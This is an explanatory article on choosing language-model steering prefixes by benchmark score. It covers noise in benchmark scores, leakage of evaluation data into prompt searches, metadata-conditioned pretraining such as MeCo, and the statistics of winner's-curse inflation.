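# Choosing Steering Prefixes by Benchmark Score: Selection, Overfitting and Held-Out Tests

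## Steering prefixes and how the best one is chosen

A steering prefix is text added before a language model's input to change how the model behaves, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model continues the text it is given, so a few extra words at the start can change the accuracy, tone, language or safety of everything that follows. Developers like prefixes because they cost almost nothing compared with retraining and work even on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

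Four kinds are common:

- a web address, such as `URL: en.wikipedia.org`
- a quality label, such as `Quality: high`
- a system prompt, such as `You are a helpful assistant.`
- an optimised token string, such as `atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally`

The web address comes from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, in which Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents with the source's domain name at the top, then put a domain name before the prompt at test time. The address can be made up, as their factquizmaster.com was. A quality label works the same way, with a grade in place of the domain name. A system prompt holds standing instructions that a developer puts before anything the user types. It can be one sentence or several pages. The search that Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*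 ended with a system prompt of 2,536 words.

An optimised token string like the one above looks random because a program builds it by swapping tokens in and out, with no requirement that the result make sense. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model takes in text. The example comes from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which used it to make a model called RoBERTa sort film reviews into positive and negative. RoBERTa got 91.4% of the test reviews right with the string and 85.2% with a prompt that the researchers had written by hand. The string goes after the review and before the blank that the model fills in, so it isn't strictly a prefix, but the search works the same way on either side of the input. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) built strings that imitate plain prompts. One that begins "onas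 books auored A gateway" replaces a request to construct a web address for a book recommendation site. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) found strings that make a model answer in German, also placed after the prompt.

Nobody can reliably tell from the wording how well a prefix will work. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tried several with Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8% accuracy and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5%, but a sentence that merges the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", gave only 49.4%. Wording that looks harmless can also greatly reduce accuracy. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, deliberately searched for a bad instruction and found one padded with trivia about honey, the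 Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Because no theory predicts such results, people try many prefixes on a benchmark and keep the one that scores highest.

### Items, scores and the error in a score

An item is a question or task together with its scoring rule, for example a maths problem and its answer, or a programming problem and its unit tests. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items. The score of a prefix is the model's average mark on those items with the prefix in place. If each mark is either right or wrong, the score is an accuracy.

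Researchers often quote that accuracy as though they had read it off a ruler. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, treats it instead as the outcome of an experiment, a noisy estimate of some quantity in a wider population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, spells out the idea. Suppose that the items on the benchmark are a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar items. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference, and for an accuracy it is

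√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy as a fraction and n the number of items. Gao and colleagues scored their models on 1,000 items per task. At an accuracy of 50% the standard error is then √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 47% to 53%. Searches for prefixes often make do with far fewer items. On Big-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 reasoning tasks with at most 250 examples each, Yang and colleagues searched on a fifth of the examples, so at most 50 items per task, where the same formula gives 7 points.

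Even this is optimistic when items come in groups. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong. On one such benchmark, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when computed by passage as when treating each question as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

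Choosing a prefix means comparing scores, and a comparison is much sharper when both prefixes face the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the analogy of an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's paper may just have been easier; if both sat the same paper, that explanation falls away. In symbols, the variance of the difference between scores A and B is

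Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the last term is large when A and B succeed and fail on the same items. Two prefixes on one model usually do. Take 1,000 items and two prefixes with scores near 50% that agree on 940 of them, while one prefix alone succeeds on 45 items and the other alone on 15. The gap is 3 points. Had the two scores come from separate sets of 1,000 items, the standard error of the gap would be 2.2 points and the result inconclusive. Item by item, on the same set, it is 0.8 points, and the gap is almost four times as large.

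Wang also distinguishes prediction noise from data noise, and both matter for prefix searches. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Data noise arises because a benchmark includes only some of the questions it could have included. Running each question many times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Rerunning does not reduce data noise, so running the winning prefix twenty times on the items used to select it gives a very steady score that is still specific to those items.

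### How people and programs search

A person or program searching for a prefix proposes some candidates, scores them, keeps the best, perhaps revises them, and repeats these steps before reporting the winner. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes the automatic methods this way. They differ mainly in who or what writes the candidates and what information the writer is given.

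To tune a prefix by hand, a person writes one, looks at the score, changes a phrase and tries again. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024), which compared hand-written "positive thinking" phrases with an automatic optimiser's prompts, says this can be enjoyable but is a very inefficient use of time.

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) uses a language model to write instructions. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) give the model a few inputs with their correct outputs, ask it what instruction could have produced them, score the suggestions and keep the highest-scoring. An optional extra round asks for variations on the best suggestions, but the top score usually stayed the same, so they left it out by default.

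At each step of OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, a model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, plus three sample items, and writes eight new instructions meant to score higher. The default is 200 steps, so a full run can produce 1,600 candidates.

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evolves a population of prompts. A language model crosses two parent prompts and then mutates the offspring, and the method keeps whichever prompts score best.

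GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, runs a candidate prompt on a small batch of items and gives a language model the full record, including error messages, so that it can work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the rewrite scores higher on the batch, GEPA tests it on a larger set of items, and it finally selects the candidate with the highest average score on that set. GEPA chooses which candidates to rewrite from all those that score best on at least one item, to avoid refining only an early leader.

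Gradient-based token search, which produces the unreadable strings, needs access to the model's weights. The method of Shin and colleagues takes one position in the string and estimates which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the correct answers. It then tests those tokens, keeps the best one and repeats.

### Where evaluation data gets in

The benchmark's items can influence the prefix on each pass through the loop. Some of this influence is intended, but it becomes a problem when the same items are later used to compute the reported score.

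Data can influence the candidate prefixes before any of them is scored. APE and OPRO both show example items to the model that writes the instructions, which can then copy the answers into its prompts. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) explicitly forbids its seed generator from doing this, since a prompt containing its own training examples would be overfitted from the start. In the winning prompt of Lumer and colleagues, nearly half the words were an answer key to the training questions. A researcher who has browsed the test questions, or who knows which phrases did well on them in earlier papers, also brings that knowledge to a supposedly fresh prefix. Shin and colleagues guarded against a related bias by writing their manual prompt before they generated any automatic ones.

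The scoring procedure determines how heavily the search relies on each benchmark item. Yang and colleagues drew one sample of 3.5% of the GSM8K training problems, about 260, and scored every candidate on it. That makes the comparison fair, for the reason Wang gives, but it also means the search picks whichever of up to 1,600 candidates best suits those particular problems. Zhou and colleagues save computation by testing every candidate on a small subset and using more items only for the promising ones, so an unlucky first subset can eliminate a good prefix.

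Keeping the highest-scoring prefix is the step where the leak is easiest to miss, because nobody has to look at an item. In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, an optimiser may track its candidates' scores on the validation items but may not read the items. This rule stops the optimiser from copying answers, but the search can still settle on a prefix that happens to suit those particular items, because it needs only the scores to do so. Most of GEPA's computing budget goes on validation runs used only to rank candidates.

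Revising prefixes lets a search use more information from the benchmark items than choosing from a fixed list does. The optimiser in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a language model the current prompt and the training items it got wrong, and asks for a better prompt. Other methods give only scores as feedback. One of the prompt templates in *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) lists earlier system prompts from worst to best with their scores and asks for improvements on the best one. Both searches are adaptive, meaning that earlier scores influence which candidates come next. The items then shape the candidates as well as the choice among them, so the number of prefixes tried no longer measures how much the search has learned from those items.

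Stopping the search is harmless if the rule for when to stop was set beforehand. GEPA runs until it has used up a set budget, and EvoPrompt runs for a set number of rounds. A person who watches the score and stops when it is high has made one more choice using the data. If that score comes from the test set, the test set has been used in the search.

Guo and colleagues choose the prompt with the highest score on their development items and report its score on separate test items. This is sound because the test scores play no part in the choice. Yang and colleagues also ran their search on training items only, but their summary of results on GSM8K lists the instruction with the highest *test* accuracy for each pairing of models, so the test scores helped decide which instructions readers see. The effect on the main claim is probably small. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work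 on this problem step-by-step.", scored 80.2% against 71.8% for the best hand-written one, and with 1,319 test problems the standard error of a single score is only about 1.1 points. The order among the top instructions is less certain, since "Break this down." scored 79.9%, a difference of about four problems.

### Training, selection and held-out items

The usual remedy is to give different items different jobs. Training items are there for the proposer to learn from: it may read them, answers and all. The selection set consists of the items whose scores decide which prefix survives; papers call it the validation or development set. A held-out set consists of items that influenced neither the writing of the prefix nor the choice of it, and only its score can stand as an estimate for new items. The published methods divide the work like this:

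| Method | What the proposer sees of the items | Scores that pick the winner | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE (Zhou and colleagues) | A few training examples | Training set | Test set |
| OPRO (Yang and colleagues) | Three training examples per step | Training set | Test set |
| EvoPrompt (Guo and colleagues) | No items, only parent prompts | Development set | Test set |
| GEPA (Agrawal and colleagues) | Training items, with a record of each run | Validation set | Test set |
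| Token search (Shin and colleagues) | Gradients from training batches | Development set | Test set |

In APE and OPRO the training set is also the selection set. Yang and colleagues defend doing without a separate validation set because, when they did set validation items aside, validation scores rose and fell along with training scores, although they also report training scores well above test scores. They argue that if every candidate overfits by a similar amount, the best on the training items is still the best overall. That may well be true, and it would justify the choice of prefix, but it would not justify reporting the training score as a measure of how the prefix performs on new items.

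A set labelled "test" is held out only if its scores played no part in choosing the prefix. Suppose a team tries 1,024 prefixes on a test set and keeps the top scorer. Even if the team never trains on the items or opens the file, the answers to those items determined which prefix it kept, and that choice can carry up to ten bits of information about them (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that a benchmark example used to guide a search is no longer only a measuring device, because it has become part of the procedure that produced the result. This can't be undone for the chosen prefix. A second team that takes the prefix from the first team's paper and runs it once on the same test set has the same problem, even though it did no searching. A team can avoid the problem by fixing its prefix before seeing any scores, which is why Gao and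 colleagues chose their web addresses without trial and error.

Reusing items is sometimes acceptable. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the goal is to do well on exactly those questions. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on 35 tasks that call for fast code for graphics chips. They let it learn from and select on the same tasks it had to solve, and they openly describe this as a way to "overfit" them. That's fine if the product is the code. A prefix for general use is different because its users will ask questions that nobody has scored yet.

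When a prefix is chosen by benchmark score, one risk is that its reported score is too high for new items of the same kind. For example, a prefix chosen for scoring 80% on a few hundred school maths problems might score lower on a few hundred more from the same source. Testing the prefix on those new problems is enough to find out. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from the question of which candidate happened to score highest in the original comparison.

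A prefix's score may be accurate for school maths while the prefix does nothing, or does harm, on legal questions or in a conversation about medication. Finding out requires test items from those other domains, because more maths problems can't settle it, even if they were carefully held out from the search. Some tests go part of the way. Lumer and colleagues searched on 48 tasks and tested on 500 others that shared no topic with them, which is a harder test than new questions on old topics. But every task was to write a cited report from the same fixed collection of documents, so a good result supports using the prefix on new topics and leaves open how it would affect other kinds of work.

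## Prefixes for models pretrained with source labels

People usually use steering prefixes with models that weren't trained to expect them, but some developers train a model with labels in advance, as Gao and colleagues did with domain names. Labelling documents during pretraining is called metadata conditioning, and putting a label before the prompt at test time is called conditional inference. This training gives a reason, independent of any benchmark score, to expect a label to steer the model.

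Pretraining text comes from many kinds of site, and the same opening words continue differently on each. Gao and colleagues mention Apple's chief executive, about whom the web holds both biographies and the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore". An ordinary model gets no label, so it has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing. Where the context leaves that open, its prediction is an average over the possibilities. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the average as a sum over sources:

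p(x | context) = Σₛ p(x | context, s) × p(s | context).

Here x is the next token and s is a source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. The first factor is the probability that x comes next if the text is from source s. The second is the weight on source s given the context.

Suppose a model assigns a half-finished sentence a 0.3 probability of coming from an encyclopedia and a 0.7 probability of coming from a forum. The correct next word has a probability of 0.9 in the encyclopedia and 0.4 on the forum. Without a source label, the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. An encyclopedia label raises this to 0.9 by removing the forum from the average, without adding any knowledge to the model.

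A label should therefore matter most when the prompt is short. A bare question could come from many sources, so the weights are spread out and the label changes them a lot. Several worked examples before the question already make the source fairly clear, so the label changes the weights less. An invented address such as factquizmaster.com has no pretraining documents, and so no term in the sum. It can steer a model only if the model generalises from the parts of the name to real sites with similar names.

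### From control codes to web addresses

CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues released in 2019, was trained on documents that began with a "control code" for their source, such as a web domain or a section of Reddit. Users could then pick a code to choose the kind of text the model generated. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) similarly tagged segments of the training text as good or bad, then put the good tag in front of the prompt at test time. According to Castillo and colleagues' summary, this made undesirable output rarer, even under adversarial prompts, and the model kept its ability on other tasks.

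Gao and colleagues wanted a model that would also work without any label. In their method, MeCo (Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown), each document follows a line with its domain name for the first 90% of training, and the model learns to predict only the document. The last 10%, the cooldown, uses plain documents. A model that saw labels throughout training averaged only 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, against 55.7% for a standard model that had never seen any. With the cooldown, the average was 56.7%. These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7%.

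The labels don't need to mean anything to produce this improvement. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average was again 56.7%. Two- or three-word topics written by another model gave 56.6%. Keeping only the ending of each address, such as "org", gave 56.2%. They conclude that labels help in training by showing which documents belong together, and an ending like "org" groups them too coarsely.

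Steering with an invented address, by contrast, depends on what the name means. Training with random strings as source labels would not teach a model to treat factquizmaster.com as a quiz site. MeCo's better scores without a prefix are therefore not evidence that prefixes work, and the prefixes need to be tested separately.

### One invented address per task

Gao and colleagues made up an address for each benchmark, using the same one for the two ARC science tests. They scored the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model with and without these prefixes, putting five worked examples before each question. The full results, which Gao and colleagues list task by task, are as follows:

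| Task | Invented address | Without (%) | With (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | www.testprepportal.com | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | www.sciencestudyquiz.com | 75.7 | 74.2 | −1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | www.sciencestudyquiz.com | 44.1 | 44.6 | +0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | www.quizsmart.com | 63.8 | 65.2 | +1.4 |
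| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | www.wikihowquiz.com | 67.3 | 67.6 | +0.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | www.factquizmaster.com | 51.2 | 51.6 | +0.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | www.basicknowledgequiz.com | 73.4 | 73.4 | 0.0 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | www.socialskillsassessment.com | 52.6 | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | www.testpreppractice.com | 64.2 | 66.0 | +1.8 |
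| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | www.factcheckfun.com | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
| **Average** | | **56.7** | **57.2** | **+0.5** |

The standard model, given the same addresses, went from 55.7% to 55.8%. Gao and colleagues report an improvement of 1.5 points, which compares the standard model without prefixes (55.7%) to MeCo with them (57.2%). MeCo was already 1 point ahead of the standard model without prefixes, so the prefixes account for only 0.5 points of the improvement.

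The evidence is also stronger for the pretraining method than for the prefixes. Gao and colleagues compared MeCo with standard pretraining at three other model sizes and on two other collections of training text, and MeCo scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher every time. They report the ten-task prefix test for only one MeCo model.

A smaller experiment gave much larger effects. Here Gao and colleagues used no worked examples, a set-up known as zero-shot, and two real addresses. One was the trivia site factmonster.com and the other was 4chan.org, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. The scores, in per cent, were:

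| Prefix | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The trivia site raised all four scores and the message board lowered all four, as expected if the address indicates what sort of text to continue. The difference between zero-shot and five-shot results also fits the sum over sources. On CommonsenseQA, five worked examples without a prefix raised the model's score by 9.1 points, from 54.7% to 63.8%. The trivia address alone raised it by 6.2 points, but a quiz-like address added only 1.4 points when used with the examples.

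In their introduction, Gao and colleagues attribute a 6-point gain on zero-shot commonsense questions to the invented address factquizmaster.com, but in their results they attribute the 6.2-point gain to factmonster.com, a real trivia site. The introduction probably has the wrong name. In the ten-task test, factquizmaster.com was paired with OpenBookQA, where it added 0.4 points. The difference matters because the training data may have included pages from factmonster.com, so its gain doesn't show that an invented address can do as well. The largest five-shot gain for an invented address is 1.8 points, on WinoGrande.

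### What avoiding trial and error secures

Gao and colleagues write that they "did not use trial-and-error when choosing the URLs", in order "to avoid overfitting to the test set". With one URL per task, fixed before scoring, no URL is selected for its score, so the score is as likely to underestimate as to overestimate performance on new questions of the same kind. This is an advantage over most of the searches described earlier, though readers have to take the statement on trust.

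The result covers only prefixes that an informed person has fitted to a known task. The people who wrote the addresses knew what each benchmark was about and what its questions looked like. Nine of the ten tasks got an address that contains "quiz", "test" or "assessment". HellaSwag, which takes some of its items from the how-to site WikiHow, got wikihowquiz.com. None of this leaks answers, and a developer who knows what a system is for may use that knowledge too. But a general assistant gets science questions, social questions and requests of no recognisable type in one stream, so somebody or something would have to choose the address each time.

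The statement also concerns only the ten invented addresses. Gao and colleagues don't say how they chose factmonster.com. They say they used the zero-shot set-up to highlight the effect of different addresses, and they report zero-shot results for four of the ten tasks. These results are fair evidence that the effect exists, but a poor guide to its usual size, because the set-up was chosen to make it visible.

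Some selection on test items remains even in the main comparison. The evaluation suite, OLMES, poses each task in two formats, one where the model picks a lettered option and one where it fills in the answer directly, and keeps the higher score. This slightly inflates the result when the two scores are close, but not when they are far apart, because then the same format would win on any set of questions. The scores with and without a prefix are both chosen this way, so most of the inflation should cancel in the difference. Some would remain if a prefix brought the two formats' scores closer together, because the score with the prefix would then be inflated more than the score without it.

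Gao and colleagues also used the ten benchmarks to compare versions of the model itself. The average score was 56.7% with a cooldown of 10% of training, 56.8% with 20% and 56.2% with 30%, and they kept 10% for simplicity. This choice can hardly have inflated the result, since they passed over the top scorer, but it means they had already used the benchmarks before testing the prefixes on them.

### Whether half a point is more than noise

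Even without selection, a gain can come from data noise, which is chance variation in which questions the benchmark contains. With 1,000 items per task, the standard error is about 1.5 points for one task's score and about 0.5 points for the ten-task average. (OpenBookQA scores seem to be based on only 500 items, since they always move in steps of 0.2.) If the two averages came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be 0.7 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

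Both averages presumably come from the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. How much more precise depends on the fraction d of items on which the address changes an answer from right to wrong or the reverse. With about 10,000 items in all, the standard error of the average gain is roughly √(d/10,000), which is 0.22 points for d = 5%, 0.32 for 10% and 0.45 for 20%. The published averages aren't enough to calculate d, so the half-point gain could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 standard errors over this range.

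A t-test across the ten tasks needs no guess about d. It compares the average change with the spread of the changes from task to task. The changes in the table above average 0.51 points, with a standard deviation of 0.96. The standard error is therefore 0.96/√10 = 0.30, and

t = 0.51/0.30 ≈ 1.7

with nine degrees of freedom. If the prefixes did nothing on average, a gain or loss this large relative to its spread would turn up about 13% of the time. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to +1.2 points. Seven tasks improved, two stayed the same and one got worse, but CommonsenseQA, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA account for nearly all of the total. Subtracting the standard model's change on each task, as a placebo, leaves a slightly smaller gain with less spread and raises t to 2.4. The prefixes probably help a little. These ten tasks alone don't establish it firmly, and they say even less about how large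 the benefit would be on an eleventh.

Gao and colleagues argue that their results are significant because the average barely changes between training runs. They took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The three averages were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Compared with that variation, a gain of 0.5 points looks very unlikely to be due to chance.

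But the deviation leaves out data noise. All three models answered the same questions, so an easy WinoGrande sample would have raised all their scores together. The deviation also misses some of the variation due to training, because the models shared the first 90% of training. In the prefix test, Gao and colleagues scored a single set of weights twice, so variation between training runs is the wrong measure for judging that model's gain, though it matters for whether another MeCo model would respond in the same way.

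The zero-shot gain of 6.2 points on CommonsenseQA is much better supported. Even if the scores with and without factmonster.com came from different questions, the standard error of their difference would be 2.2 points. The gain is the largest of the eight changes in that experiment, so chance probably inflated it somewhat, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The 1.1-point gain on ARC-Easy could easily be noise.

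### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and could not reproduce MeCo's advantage. With five worked examples, their MeCo model and their standard model both averaged 46.7% on nine tasks. With no examples, the MeCo model averaged 46.2% and the standard model 46.7%. They suggest this may be because they used different training data, a different model and evaluation software other than OLMES.

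Their own variant did better. It used full web addresses instead of domain names, and mixed the 10% of unlabelled text in throughout training rather than saving it for the end. Tested without a label, it scored 47.8% with five worked examples, 1.1 points above the standard model. With no examples it scored 46.9%, almost the same as the standard model. On this evidence, training with addresses improves scores only when the prompt is fairly long.

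Fan and colleagues then tried conditional inference with five examples, choosing a suitable label for each task by hand. For most science and common-sense tasks they used real reference sites, including factmonster.com. The average rose from 47.8% to 48.3%, the same half-point gain that Gao and colleagues found. The same t-test across the nine tasks gives t ≈ 2.0, or a 1-in-12 chance of a change that large if the labels did nothing. Pooling the two experiments puts the gain at about 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.2, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But this pooled figure is less certain than the standard error suggests, because eight benchmarks appear in both experiments and quirks in the same questions may have raised both averages. Fan and colleagues also don't say whether they compared several labels before choosing one for each task.

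They trained two further models, one with topic and format labels, such as "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article", and one with quality scores. A matching topic label raised the first model's score from 46.7% to 47.5%. With "Quality Score: 5" before every task, the second model's average rose from 46.6% to 47.0%, a change well within the noise. Even with their labels, both models scored below the address-trained model with no label, which reached 47.8%. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of label in training mattered more here than the prefix at test time.

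For free-form writing the order was different. Fan and colleagues strengthened the label's influence by computing the model's raw scores for the next token (its logits) twice, once with the label and once without, and exaggerating the difference:

logits = logits without label + γ × (logits with label − logits without label).

At γ = 1 this is ordinary conditional inference, and a larger γ steers more strongly. GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 prompts about health on a scale of 1 to 10. The topic-trained model averaged 8.0 with no label, 8.3 with a health label and 9.1 when γ was raised to 1.5. The value 1.5 was chosen by searching over γ using GPT-4o's ratings, so if the search used the same 50 prompts, the 9.1 partly reflects that selection. The label clearly has an effect, but strong steering can make the answers worse. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 4, the model explained that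 Julius Caesar was assassinated because he "wore too much jewelry".

### Short prompts and finer labels

An experiment with an artificial language suggests why label-trained models have trouble with short prompts. For *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated text from 32 grammars. Each grammar combined five two-way choices of rules, and a label could disclose none, one, three or all five. Half of the training texts carried the label. They then gave each model the start of a sequence, without a label, and counted how often its completion was grammatical.

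| Choices in the label | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With a five-token prompt, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely. By 25 tokens they had caught up, and those with one or three choices in the label were slightly ahead. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of sum that opened this section. Labels in training make it easier to learn how each source continues a text, p(x | context, s). But a model that is often given the source gets less practice at inferring it from the text, p(s | context). With a long prompt the source is easy to infer, so the model benefits from having learned better continuations. With a short prompt it picks the wrong grammar. Training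 with labels improved next-token prediction only if the label was also present at test time.

A prefix at test time supplies the information that such a model is bad at inferring. That would explain why factmonster.com added so much in the zero-shot test and the invented addresses so little after five examples. Part of a prefix's gain may therefore be making up for a weakness that label training introduced. Gao and colleagues give no zero-shot scores for their standard model, so we can't tell how much of the 6.2 points comes from this. Real web text is also far less tidy than 32 grammars. Fan and colleagues saw no benefit with short prompts, but they also saw no drop comparable to the collapse in the table.

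The amount of information in a label also mattered for real text. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier set-up with coarse and fine versions of the same labels, and tested every model with five examples and no label. A quality score with three levels gave 46.6%, about the same as standard training at 46.7%, while one at least ten times finer gave 47.3%. Topic and format labels from a fixed list of 576 combinations gave 46.7%, and free-form ones written by a language model gave 47.3%. Full addresses still gave the best result, at 47.7%, ahead of the domain name alone (47.2%) and the rest of the address alone (46.9%). Combining an address with a fine quality score sped up learning at first but gave no advantage over standard training by the end.

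Fan and colleagues averaged three training runs for every version that beat the standard model. This is good practice, because a version that came out ahead by luck in training will tend to score lower when retrained. The score for full addresses went from 47.8% in the single earlier run to 47.7%, so little of it was due to that kind of luck. But repeating the training doesn't reduce the luck that comes from which questions are in the nine benchmarks, since every run was tested on the same ones.

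Finer labels make it harder to choose a prefix. When there are three quality levels, the top one is the obvious choice, but millions of web addresses include many plausible candidates, and there is no rule for choosing among them. That makes it much more tempting to try several and keep the best.

### Work from 2026

Developers have since trained larger models with source labels. Step 3.5 Flash, an open model with 11 billion active parameters, was trained on text that began with its content type, language, domain and source. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives efficiency as the motive, because the label makes the text that follows easier to predict. Early in training the model learned to predict the labels too, but its developers later left them out of the loss, as Gao and colleagues had done from the start.

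*MAPLE* (2026) compares training with source labels to adding them at test time, using questions whose right answer depends on the country. In news text, keeping the labels during pretraining brought a "modest but consistent benefit" over supplying them only at test time. Most of the benefit probably came from the web address, partly because it often contains a country code. A prefix is well suited to these questions because they have several valid answers and the label indicates which one applies, whereas most school science questions have one right answer wherever they appear.

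Castillo and colleagues worry that later text can easily undo a label. In an ordinary model, whoever writes the context controls how much weight the model gives each source, and a few forum-like sentences may be enough to shift it into a "Reddit mode". Their model, MANCELLE-3B, therefore takes its labels through a separate channel that the text cannot alter, so the labels are not strictly a prefix. It has 844 labels for features of the coming passage, and a user can request, rule out or leave open each one. The team reports that it steers more strongly than prompting does on comparable open models, and that it resists prompts optimised to push it the other way. But it offers far more settings than a one-line prefix with a web address, so anyone who tunes them against a benchmark will face the same selection problem on a larger scale.

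## Why the best of many scores is too high

A prefix's score is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which items the benchmark contains. Choosing the highest score favours prefixes whose errors raised their scores, so the winner tends to score lower on new items. Selection inflation is the winner's score on the selection set minus its expected score on fresh items from the same source. Statisticians also call it the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

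The page *Optimizer's curse* gives an example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with a standard error of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

### Equally good candidates

Suppose that N candidates have the same true accuracy, and that their errors are independent and roughly normal with standard error s. The expected inflation is then

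c(N) × s,

where c(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. To calculate it, let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw falls below z. All N draws fall below z with probability Φ(z)ᴺ, so the largest has density N φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹, where φ is the usual bell curve. Averaging z over that density gives

c(N) = ∫ z N φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz.

At an accuracy of 57%, close to the averages in the MeCo experiments, s is √(0.57 × 0.43/1,000), or 1.57 points, on 1,000 items. On 100 items it is 4.95 points. The winner's score is then too high by the following amounts:

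| Candidates | c(N) | Inflation on 1,000 items (points) | Inflation on 100 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.1 | 16.0 |

The first few candidates inflate the top score the most. On 1,000 items, going from 1 candidate to 10 adds 2.4 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.1. Adding items reduces the inflation slowly, because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top score on a leaderboard of closely matched models is inflated in the same way, so halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

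Textbooks often replace c(N) with the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high for searches of ordinary size. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the approximation gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four candidates. For 100 candidates, it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51.

The winner's gain over the starting prompt is too high by the same amount as the winner's score, provided that nobody chose the starting prompt on the same items. Even a single candidate's gain can be too high if its developer reports it only when the candidate beats the starting prompt. Hu and Tang give the example of a candidate that is truly worse than the starting prompt by one standard error of the measured gain. It beats the starting prompt about one time in six, and in those cases the measured gain is 1.53 standard errors too high on average.

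### Errors that candidates share

Real candidates all face the same items, so they share part of their error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one wins.

Let ρ be the correlation between two candidates' errors. Each error then has a shared part, with variance ρs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)s². The shared part averages zero and moves all the scores together. Only the candidates' own errors influence the choice, so the inflation is

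c(N) × s × √(1 − ρ).

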